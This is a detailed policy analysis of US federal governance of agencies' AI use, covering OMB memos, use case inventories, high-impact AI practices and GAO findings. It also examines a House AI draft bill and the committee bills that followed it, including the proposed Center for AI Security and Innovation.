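Every agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. At the largest agencies, the officer must be a senior executive. An agency can give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

The chief AI officer position first came from Biden's executive order, according to OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It survived the order's revocation only because M-25-21 required it again.

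The chief AI officer keeps the agency's AI inventory, advises the agency's head, tracks high-impact uses and oversees compliance with the risk rules. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. OMB runs a council of chief AI officers, which will end in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

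The same officer has to promote AI adoption, check that the agency manages the risks, and decide whether to waive the rules. Combining these jobs can speed up decisions, and an officer who understands a system is well placed to judge its dangers. But it also lets someone whose success depends partly on getting AI into use decide when a safeguard is too burdensome.

### Use case inventories

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to send their latest inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025 and post public versions by January 28, 2026. The administration had moved the publication date from December 2 because of the 43-day government shutdown.

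An inventory lists AI that an agency is developing, buying, piloting or using, or has recently retired. For most uses, the agency has to describe the problem the AI is supposed to solve, the AI's outputs and the data behind it, and say whether it involves personal information. If a deployed use is high-impact, the agency also has to answer questions about testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards.

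Agencies can report 20 common kinds of use together on a checklist, including drafting documents, generating code, sorting email and unlocking phones by facial recognition. The total number of entries is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI, because a chatbot that thousands of employees use for first drafts might appear only on the checklist, while a small experimental tool gets its own entry.

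Agencies leave national security systems and most basic and applied research out of their AI inventories. They can also withhold a use from the public version for the same reasons they could withhold a government record, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. OMB still receives the withheld entries.

### What counts as high-impact AI?

AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services.

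M-25-21 lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, deciding benefits claims and screening people for federal jobs. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact. An official must then document the decision and notify the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary unless law or government policy prevents it.

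Suppose an agency wants to use AI to recommend which disability claims to deny. If the recommendation is a principal basis for the decision, the agency has to follow seven practices:

1. **Test the system before using it.** The tests should reflect real conditions, such as the mix of claims the agency receives. If the vendor won't share its model, the agency can submit sample claims and study the answers.
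2. **Complete an impact assessment.** This covers the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. **Monitor the system.** For example, staff might check whether it starts recommending more denials after a software update.
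4. **Train the people who use it.** The claims staff need to know how to interpret this particular system's recommendations.
5. **Provide human oversight.** When practicable, there should also be a fail-safe, such as sending unusual claims straight to a person.
6. **Offer human review and appeals.** The agency can use its existing appeals process if that process also covers decisions made with AI.
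7. **Take feedback.** Users and the public should be able to comment on the system.

These practices are reasonable, and the first two would catch many bad systems before they harmed anyone. But several have qualifications such as "where feasible" or "when appropriate", and agencies decide for themselves what those phrases mean. The independent reviewer can raise concerns, but the official who accepts the risk can go ahead anyway.

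An appeal or an audit also needs records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't automatically create a federal record. An AI output is more likely to count as one if the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it to others. Even then, agencies can destroy some AI records once they no longer need them or have created the next version. If a caseworker relied on an AI summary to deny a claim and the agency kept only the final letter, it would be difficult to find out later whether an error in the summary caused the denial.

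### The "principal basis" test

The seven practices apply only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision. In the disability example, the agency could argue that the AI doesn't meet this condition because it only highlights evidence and a caseworker decides. M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a caseworker isn't enough to avoid the rules. The agency would have to show that the caseworker doesn't rely mainly on the AI. A caseworker with 60 claims to decide in a day might rely on it heavily, whatever the agency's procedures require.

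Pre-employment screening, for example, is on the list of presumed high-impact uses. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM said that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants likely isn't in the category that needs extra risk management. This is consistent with the list if a person actually evaluates the applicants. But if a manager reads only the applications that an AI tool ranks highest, the tool has in effect rejected everyone else.

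Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studied the latest inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, suggested asking instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply but would cover many more systems, including some that only sort documents. OMB could reduce the extra work by requiring fewer safeguards for less important systems.

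### Deadlines, pilots and waivers

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses followed the seven practices. With two exceptions, an agency must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply.

Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible, and it should follow the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 doesn't set a maximum size or length for a pilot, so a large agency could describe a system that handles thousands of cases as limited.

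The chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system, but only if following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, an agency might waive advance testing of a tool it urgently needs after a hurricane. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

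The agency also has to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it. If the use is secret, it has to publish the number of such uses and how many practices it waived for each. But OMB's list of inventory fields has no separate field for waivers, and the summaries are on agencies' own websites, so anyone who wanted a government-wide total would have to collect them from dozens of sites.

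M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using noncompliant AI. OMB can ask for the agency's documents and conduct "periodic accountability reviews", but the memo doesn't require an outside audit or give people harmed by the AI a new right to sue. Those people would have to rely on other laws, such as those that let people appeal a denial of benefits.

### Rules for buying AI

A second OMB memo from April 2025, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction* reports that the memo gave agencies 270 days to revise their procedures for acquiring AI and told them to use American-made products as much as possible. M-25-21 also makes recommendations for contracts, which include preventing vendors from using government data without permission to improve their commercial products and avoiding dependence on one vendor.

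A third memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, deals with political bias. It stems from Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order told OMB to write guidance by November 20, 2025. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, lists the memo among federal AI policies with a web address dated December 2025.

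According to GAO, the order told OMB that vendors should be able to show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Where practicable, agencies should not require vendors to hand over model weights. OMB also had to let vendors meet the principles in different ways, and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate.

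Asking for disclosure is sensible because no test can determine whether a model is neutral on every political question. Disclosing a system prompt can reveal an instruction to favor one side, but not a bias the model acquired in training.

GSA added its own contract terms for AI in 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the terms took effect on October 19 and include changes that some industry groups had asked for. The terms can reach many vendors and, unlike M-25-21, give agencies a contract they can enforce against a company that breaks it.

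### What the latest inventory contains

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 1,757 in 2024, while FedScoop gives nearly 70%. FedScoop's figure is better because the 2024 inventory ultimately included 2,133 uses. The 1,757 figure seems to be an earlier count.

Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began including research and development that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total still grew by about half.

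Most of the listed uses weren't in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the list from OMB's data file, counts:

| Stage | Uses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Not in any of these | 338 | 9% |

It also lists 445 high-impact uses, or 12% of the total. In 2024, roughly 340 uses, or about 16%, were in the equivalent Biden-era categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The share fell even though the number rose, partly because NASA added hundreds of research projects with little effect on the public.

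Agencies decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact, about one for every four that kept the label. Many agencies said this was because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more uses of AI than any other agency but very few high-impact ones, although its work includes public health and health insurance.

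Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 3 deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. An agency might remove the label because it reviewed the system more carefully and found the label was wrong, or because removing it is easier than completing seven practices. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied unless they know the agency's reasoning.

Agencies' AI inventories can change within months. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its inventory on February 10, almost two weeks late, and its current files date from April and May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

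The inventory has other gaps. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report on themselves, that some offices don't know what to include, and that the lists leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Some entries lack the permanent ID numbers needed to track a system from year to year. Friedler also found that Veterans Affairs published less about its safeguards than it had the year before.

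Because of these problems, the inventory is limited as evidence of compliance, since it can show that an agency claims to have tested a system but not whether the test was adequate. Still, it gives reporters and auditors a list of systems to ask about, and the 110 exclusions would have been much harder to notice without it.

### What GAO has found

GAO's reviews are the closest thing to an outside check on agencies' compliance. The first major one, released in December 2023, covered 23 civilian agencies and about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of which were in operation. GAO found incomplete and inaccurate inventories and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, and the other 16 had not carried out theirs.

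That record is poor, though the rules changed twice while agencies were working to meet them. An agency that started planning for the Biden memo in 2024 had to start again when OMB replaced that memo in 2025.

In a September 2025 report, GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and found 94 current AI requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it. GAO described the requirements but didn't test whether agencies meet them. OMB, which is responsible for 15 of the 94, declined to meet with GAO and didn't respond to a request for comments. GAO addressed the report to members of Congress including Obernolte.

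In March 2026, GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* reported an expert panel's concerns about privacy, including that AI may reveal sensitive information in the raw data it uses. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess effects on privacy before they deploy AI, but only for high-impact uses. An AI tool that summarizes personnel files could expose private information but not count as high-impact, because it isn't the principal basis for any decision.

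### Which rules could a president withdraw?

| Rule | Where it comes from | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance and agency plans | AI in Government Act | Expires in 2036 or 2037 |
| Public inventories | Advancing American AI Act and a 2020 executive order | Statute expires in February 2028; president can revoke the order |
| Privacy and security in AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act | Expires on December 23, 2027 |
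| Chief AI officers | M-25-21 | OMB can withdraw it |
| Minimum practices and the duty to stop noncompliant AI | M-25-21 | OMB can withdraw them |
| Neutrality rules for language models | 2025 executive order and M-26-04 | President can revoke the order; OMB can withdraw the memo |

When OMB was preparing the 2024 memo, a commenter doubted that it had the authority to require agencies to stop using noncompliant AI. OMB (2024) answered that both the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act supported the requirement.

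The statutes may allow OMB to impose the duty, but they don't clearly require it to. The AI in Government Act requires the memo to "inform" policies, "recommend" approaches and "identify" best practices, and a memo that only gave advice would probably comply. Whether OMB has the authority to impose the duty matters little for departments whose heads answer to the president and would follow its instructions anyway. It could matter more for independent regulatory agencies, which M-25-21 also covers and which have traditionally had more freedom from the White House.

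GAO calculates that OMB has to issue its next update by April 3, 2027. OMB could keep, strengthen or drop the minimum practices, and agencies would then have 180 days to publish new plans.

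## What would the draft add to the rules on agencies' use of AI?

The draft would add very little. The House text would order one GAO report, set rules for some outside workers, and have the Center offer agencies help they could decline. It would also start a study of federal pressure on AI platforms and a plan for public datasets. It would not require any agency to list its uses of AI, test a system before relying on it, or let people appeal its decisions. Nor would it change OMB's memos or the expiration dates in the two existing statutes.

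### The GAO report

Section 122 would have GAO report once, within a year, on regulatory impediments to AI innovation. The report would have five parts:

- examples of federal statutes and regulations that directly affect AI innovation, including companies' ability to compete, and of voluntary standards that the government helped develop;
- an evaluation of the government's progress in adopting AI and using it to improve services;
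- an evaluation, with examples, of cases in which AI helps agencies serve the public or combat fraud, along with ways to increase federal use of AI;
- examples of statutes and regulations on infrastructure and energy that "unduly burden" AI systems;
- recommendations for new laws or administrative action to increase the rate of innovation.

Only the two evaluations concern agencies' own use of AI, and both treat wider use as the goal. Although the section's heading includes the word "risks," GAO would not have to look for errors, harm to the public or violations of people's rights, or check whether agencies follow OMB's safeguards. The draft covers risks more thoroughly in Section 424, which would have GAO study how liquid cooling systems in data centers fail, including pump failures and fluid leaks, and how to limit the damage.

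GAO could interpret section 122 broadly enough to cover wrong decisions. An evaluation of whether AI has improved the quality of government services would be incomplete without them, and GAO's past reviews suggest that its auditors would want to examine them. But a report that covered only barriers and success stories would also satisfy the section.

Section 122 lists only statutes, regulations and voluntary standards as the rules GAO's report on impediments would cover. That leaves out OMB's memos, which contain the rules most likely to slow down an agency that wants to deploy AI. GAO could still discuss the memos among the ways to increase federal use of AI. Because its recommendations would have to aim at faster innovation, advance testing or an appeals process could look like an obstacle there.

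If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, the report would be due on January 1, 2028, weeks before the inventory requirement expires. That would be a good time for GAO to advise Congress on whether to renew the requirement, but section 122 doesn't require the report to cover that.

Agencies would at least have to respond to recommendations that GAO addressed to them. A general federal law requires an agency to tell Congress in writing within 180 days what it has done or plans to do about a GAO recommendation, though the agency can answer that it plans to do nothing.

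### Outside fellows and contractors

The draft's firmest rule for agencies is in Section 432, which requires certification that a "temporary fellow" doing AI work under the act will not perform an inherently governmental function.

The draft takes its definition of "inherently governmental function" partly from a 1998 law, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act. The term means work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees have to do it. Examples include awarding a contract, setting an agency's policy and directing federal employees. Gathering information and giving advice usually don't count.

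A researcher on loan to the Center from an AI company could test a model or advise the director on whether to license an auditor, but could not make the licensing decision. The Center might have many such staff, since its annual report would have to recommend ways to recruit people, including rotations and fellowships that draw on companies' expertise. Some might still receive a salary from a company whose auditors the Center licenses.

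Every year, the agency's inspector general would report how many temporary fellows the agency used and under what authority it hired them. For each fellow, the report would also cover who paid for the work, what it was, and whether the fellow and the agency had followed the certification rule. The payment information is probably the most valuable, because it could reveal conflicts of interest that a job title would not.

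The term "temporary fellow" is misleading because it includes contractors and consultants and has no time limit, so a contractor who had worked at an agency for ten years would count as one.

The words "under this Act" limit the rule to work the draft authorizes, which excludes most federal AI work. If a contractor's engineer built a chatbot for the Social Security Administration, for example, nobody would have to sign a certification, because the draft would not have authorized the chatbot. Representative Jay Obernolte's summary leaves out those words and describes a broader rule for any outside worker who "performs AI-related work for an agency".

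The rule might be even narrower than that. The draft would put the Center's duties and several research programs into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. An agency could argue that a contractor in one of those programs works under the 2020 act rather than under "this Act". The rule would then cover mainly the programs that the draft creates separately, such as the testbeds. A court might well reject the argument, but the sponsors could prevent it by adding a few words.

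The audit clause, by contrast, is too broad. Once an agency has signed one certification, its inspector general must audit all of the agency's use of temporary fellows, even for work unrelated to AI or the act. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so under a literal reading, one certification for the testbed program could require the department's inspector general to count tens of thousands of people, most of whom have no connection to the program. The drafters probably meant to cover only the fellows who need certifications.

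Section 432 has no penalty for a missing certification and doesn't require an agency to stop work that breaks the rule. It also applies only to people, not software. It would bar an agency from letting a contractor decide who gets a benefit, but not from buying a system from the same contractor and approving almost everything the system recommended.

### Help from the Center

Four of the Center's 27 duties deal with agencies' own use or testing of AI:

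- **Duty (N)** is to produce resources that agencies can use to evaluate AI systems for their own missions.
- **Duty (O)** is to hold meetings twice a year with agencies, companies and others. The meetings would share good practices for building AI evaluations and speed up national standards in areas such as biotechnology, agriculture and health care.
- **Duty (U)** is to examine how the government could use AI against fraud and other unfair or deceptive practices.
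- **Duty (W)** is to help agencies, companies and, where appropriate, states develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

Duty (N) could be the most useful. OMB already requires agencies to test high-impact AI, but an office that processes pensions may not employ anyone who knows how to design the test. The Center could give the office a set of made-up pension claims with known correct answers, software to run the test, and instructions for judging how far to trust the score. The Center already publishes guidance on the statistics of AI testing and helps the General Services Administration with evaluations.

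The mention of states in duty (W) matters because states run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, and OMB's memos on AI don't bind them. A state agency that wanted to test an eligibility system could use the same methods as a federal agency.

The draft would give all four duties to the Center's director and none to the agencies. An agency could skip the meetings and ignore the test materials without breaking any rule. The director could not demand to see an agency's AI system or its test results. The duties would also expire after three years, along with the rest of the section on the Center.

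Voluntary help could still improve testing more than another mandate would. Many agencies have struggled to meet existing requirements, and another one would not give them the staff to do better. Voluntary help would work best for agencies that want to test their systems properly but don't know how, and would do little where an agency doesn't want to find out how often its system is wrong.

### Federal pressure on AI platforms

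The study in section 141 concerns "jawboning", which the draft defines as an official or unofficial effort by someone in the federal government to influence a person or company to restrict, promote or change lawful expression. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to conduct the study and a year to report to two committees of Congress.

The draft defines "AI platform" to include any automated service that ranks or recommends content, so the study would cover search engines and social media feeds as well as chatbots. Its definition of jawboning doesn't require a threat, so it would seem to include a federal health official asking a developer to correct a chatbot's mistaken answer about a drug recall.

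The administration would also be studying its own policies. OMB's neutrality rules encourage companies that sell language models to the government to change the models' answers, which arguably counts as influence over content. The government could reply that any customer may specify what it buys, and section 141 requires the report to consider "lawful government speech". The Center, which is part of the secretary's own department, also talks to developers about which requests their models should refuse. GAO or an inspector general would be a more independent author.

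The secretary's report would have to recommend legislation that lets people seek redress when an agency suppresses lawful expression on an AI platform or alters the information the platform provides. The recommendations would cover injunctions, damages, recordkeeping by agencies and possible roles for inspectors general. This is the draft's only step toward a remedy against a federal agency over AI. It would not help someone whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped because of an AI system, since that harm does not involve speech.

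### Public datasets

Section 421 concerns the data that agencies supply to AI developers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would identify 20 datasets from federally funded research as priorities, favoring data that companies are unlikely to produce without federal money. For example, a company has little reason to pay for a clean archive of failed chemistry experiments, although the archive could help train a model that designs new materials.

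The office would have to take public comments before it finished the list. It would also have to consider national security threats and whether the data represents the whole US population. A separate interagency committee would make sure the work followed privacy law. Agencies could still withhold information from a public dataset.

Section 421 would place one small duty on agencies. An agency that created or improved a dataset under the section would have to add it to its existing data inventory. That inventory is separate from the AI use case inventory, so it would not show the public how the agency uses AI.

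Section 421 sets no deadline for the list, though a report on lessons learned is due within a year of the law's passage. The section also refers to Energy Department programs under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

### What the draft leaves out

A few other provisions would affect agencies indirectly. Section 422 would set up prize competitions whose possible subjects include modernizing old government software and detecting fentanyl at the border. Section 255 would have the Labor Department study, among other things, how it could use AI to help decide workers' petitions for aid. The section doesn't mention safeguards for using AI in these benefit decisions.

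The definition of catastrophic risk also has an exception for "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that could accidentally kill more than 50 people, neither the developer's risk plan nor the developer's auditor would have to address that danger.

Section 113 would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI. It could help someone at a company that sells AI to the government, because its definition of an employer includes contractors. The definition doesn't clearly include federal agencies, whose employees have their own whistleblower law. It's also unclear whether failing to follow an OMB memo would count as a violation of federal law or of "related rules and regulations".

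The 269-page draft would not require agencies to keep an inventory of AI uses, assess the effects of a system, tell people when AI contributed to a decision about them, or offer human review. It also would not require agencies to have chief AI officers or to stop using a system that fails OMB's standards.

### An example: flagging fraudulent claims

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It buys an AI system that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The system would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged claims would be honest, even though the system classifies about 95% of all claims correctly.

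If a flag alone is enough for the agency to freeze payment, OMB's presumption that such uses are high-impact would be hard to rebut. The minimum practices would then apply unless the agency had a waiver or ran the system as a pilot. If the system matched the agency's records with another agency's, the Privacy Act would generally also require the agency to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off benefits.

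| Stage | Existing rules | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | Advance testing and an impact assessment | Optional test materials and advice from the Center |
| Installing it with outside engineers | Ordinary contracting rules | Nothing, because the work isn't "under this Act" |
| Telling the public | Entry in the use case inventory | Nothing |
| Freezing a payment | Human oversight, review and appeal | Nothing |
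| Finding that the system breaks OMB's rules | Agency must stop using it | Nothing |
| Hearing from a contractor's whistleblower | Existing whistleblower laws | More protection, if the report concerns a violation of federal law |
| Reporting to Congress | No regular report on results | A possible mention in the GAO report |

If the system used a frontier model, the developer's public report would have to describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. An agency that read the report might learn that the developer advised against using the model to decide benefits claims. But the draft's audits cover only catastrophic risks, and wrongly frozen payments would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people they affected.

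The GAO report could present this system as a success. Section 122 calls for examples of AI combating fraud, and the report could meet that requirement by describing the 900 fraudulent claims without mentioning the 4,950 honest ones. Duty (U) is similarly one-sided, since it covers how AI could fight fraud but leaves out false accusations. The draft would not require the director to count false accusations, though a competent director would do so anyway, because nobody can judge a fraud detector without knowing how often it is wrong.

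### Is this accountability?

FedScoop's opening sentence describes the draft as calling for "accountability", while the line below the headline has the word "oversight" instead.

The argument for calling this "accountability" is that the word includes having to explain yourself to someone with power over you, and Congress controls agencies' budgets. A GAO report would show members of Congress which agencies had made progress, and they could question the heads of the others at hearings. An order from Congress would also require GAO to study the subject. OMB declined to meet with GAO in 2025, but it might find it harder to refuse if a statute had ordered the work.

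This argument is fair, but it leaves open what agencies would have to explain. Section 122 would mostly measure how far they had adopted AI and what benefits it had brought. By that measure, an agency that rushed a fraud detector into use could look better than one that spent six months testing its detector first. Section 122 doesn't require GAO to look for mistakes, though people usually want accountability so that someone will answer for them.

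The draft's wording does little to support the description. The draft uses the word "accountability" three times, apart from in the Government Accountability Office's name. One use is in a heading about community colleges, and another concerns people who receive grants for open-source software. Only the third, in section 141, is about federal agencies, and it makes their accountability one subject of the study on jawboning.

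"Oversight" therefore describes the GAO report better than "accountability" does. The best evidence for "accountability" is section 432, which FedScoop's article doesn't mention. In that section's yearly audits, an official with some independence would check whether an agency had followed a specific rule, but the audits would cover only a small part of what agencies do with AI.

There are reasons to leave the rest to OMB. It can revise a memo faster than Congress can amend a law, and a detailed statute written for the AI of 2026 could soon be out of date. But Congress could put a few basic duties into law, such as testing and appeals, and let OMB work out the details.

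### Bills that would bind agencies

Three Senate bills from 2023 and 2024 would have done roughly that. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate committee that oversees how agencies operate, introduced each with Republican support.

- The AI LEAD Act of 2023 would have required agencies to have chief AI officers and AI strategies. OMB's current memo has similar requirements, but OMB can withdraw it.
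- The Transparent Automated Governance Act of 2023 would have had OMB direct agencies to tell people when they used automated systems to make important decisions about them, and to let those people appeal to a human.
- The PREPARED for AI Act of 2024 would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying or using it, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It would also have required terms in AI contracts on matters such as privacy, civil rights and the reporting of harmful incidents.

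In the fraud example, the PREPARED for AI Act would have made risk assessment a legal duty that a new president could not withdraw. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have helped the 4,950 honest claimants more, because they would have learned that an automated system was involved and could have asked a person to review the decision.

None of the three became law, and all of them lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A senator who wanted to revive one would have to introduce it again. Peters and Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who cosponsored the PREPARED for AI Act, both decided not to run for reelection in 2026, so a future version would need new sponsors. (A different AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, concerns AI companies' liability for harmful products.)

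The draft's sponsors could make a smaller change than taking up any of these bills by amending the number of years in the 2022 statute to extend the inventory requirement beyond February 2028. Section 301 would extend an expiring cybersecurity law in a similar way, by replacing one year with another.

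## What became of these proposals in Congress?

None of the draft's proposals had become law by early December 2026. House members put several of them into separate bills, and the two most important split up the Center's proposed duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write the Center into law with a fifth of the draft's yearly funding and no power over companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the audit system to a new Commerce Department official, and it doesn't mention the Center. Neither bill includes the GAO report on agencies' use of AI. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

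| Part of the draft | Related House bill | Committee action |
|---|---|---|
| Section 102, on the Center | H.R. 9363 | Science Committee approved it 29–0 |
| Sections 111 and 112, on developers and audits | H.R. 9925 | No vote as of mid-September |
| Section 122, the GAO report on agencies and AI | None of these bills | None |
| Section 123, the template for documenting models | H.R. 6461 | Science Committee approved it 35–0 |
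| Section 421, on public datasets | H.R. 9341, which has a similar aim | Science Committee approved it 29–0 |
| Section 424, the GAO study of liquid cooling | An amendment to H.R. 9372 | Science Committee approved the bill 34–1 |

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on June 18, two weeks after releasing the draft. Its four original cosponsors include Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee worked from a rewrite dated June 22, which differs from section 102 on most of the main points.

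| | Section 102 of the draft | H.R. 9363, June 22 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Location | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Duties | 27 | 7 |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Fees from companies | Yes | No |
| Licensing of auditors | Yes, with section 112 | No |
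| Experts hired outside the normal rules | No limit | 15 |
| Sunset | 3 years | 5 years |

The bill's new name for the center keeps the abbreviation CAISI but, like the draft's, differs from the one the administration now uses. The bill's entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" where the text has "Security". The bill also refers to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", an official who doesn't exist. This is presumably a mistake for NIST's director, whose title is Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology.

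Most of the Center's current work would fit into the director's seven duties. The director would evaluate AI systems from the United States and its adversaries, make voluntary agreements with developers, help NIST's laboratories with standards, and compare American progress with that of adversaries. The director would also check whether companies follow the voluntary standards and what stops them from doing so.

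The House Science Committee text allows these voluntary agreements to cover both classified and unclassified tests. That could help the Center, since Trump's June 2 order gave the job of building classified cyber tests to other agencies. Those agencies would keep that job under the bill, but they could no longer argue that the Center only does unclassified work.

Much of the work would apply only to "covered" AI systems, those with implications for national or economic security. NIST's director, acting through the Center's director, would have 180 days to publish a definition, in coordination with the director of national intelligence and others. It would almost certainly include a model that helps someone write malware, but probably not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

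None of the Center's seven duties in H.R. 9363 concerns agencies' own use of AI. The draft would have had the Center produce resources for agencies that want to test their AI systems, but H.R. 9363 drops this. The Center might still be able to do some of this work under a clause that allows any other action needed for its general activities, but an agency would depend on the director's willingness to help.

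H.R. 9363 expressly gives the Center's director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. This avoids the conflict that would arise if the Center both tested companies' models on a voluntary basis and oversaw their auditors. It also suits those who want the Center's work to stay voluntary, such as the James Madison Institute.

The authorized $20 million a year is less than the roughly $28 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Although the bill is meant to strengthen the Center, an authorization that low could make the Center harder to fund. The House rule against unauthorized appropriations also applies to amounts above an authorization, so the bill could give opponents a reason to challenge the president's request.

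The section's spending dates don't match its sunset date. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the section would expire on January 1, 2032, three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes spending.

The limit of 15 experts may also include the Center's ordinary employees, though the drafters probably meant it to apply only to the experts with special pay. The limit covers appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the power to appoint ordinary employees. If it is read literally, the Center could hire only 15 people under the bill, although $20 million would pay for more than 40 at IFP's estimated costs.

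### The June 25 markup

The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 without opposition on June 25 at a markup, a meeting where a committee amends bills and votes on them. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's top Democrat, called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026).

According to the House Science Committee's record, members adopted three changes to the Center's work by voice vote, all from Democrats:

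- Bill Foster of Illinois added the development of standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.
- Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability. The June 22 text already mentioned interpretability, but only as a subject for voluntary standards.
- George Whitesides of California added the assessment of trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers.

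The Whitesides amendment could be the most useful to Congress. If AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors, their abilities could improve faster than lawmakers expect, and the developers would know first. But the Center would still depend on companies to share their internal data voluntarily.

Members withdrew four other amendments. Obernolte had offered two of them, one to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and one to let the Center hire enough experts for its work. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" but hoped to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

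Babin also supported more money. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee, Babin said that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but wanted to authorize the Center in a way that didn't "undermine future progress on the bill". Babin didn't name the obstacle, but a likely one is that some members who would vote for a $20 million office would object to one that cost five times as much.

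The third withdrawn amendment, from Lofgren, would have authorized appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans". That phrase may have referred to the Technology Modernization Fund loan that paid for part of the Center's recent work. The fourth, from Foushee, would have added child safety assessments, extending the Center's work well beyond national security.

The 29–0 vote is good evidence that both parties on the committee want the Center written into law, but weaker evidence that they agree on what kind of center it should be, since members put off decisions about its budget and staffing.

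### Other bills for NIST

The committee approved nine other AI and data center bills that day. Several give NIST itself work that resembles parts of the draft.

H.R. 6461, the READ AI Models Act, would have NIST run a pilot program on voluntary templates and guidance for documenting AI models. The bill's low number shows that it predates the draft, so section 123 probably came from it. Obernolte introduced the bill with Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat. Lofgren supported it, arguing that developers document their models so differently that customers have trouble comparing them. The committee amended the bill to bar "foreign countries of concern" from participating.

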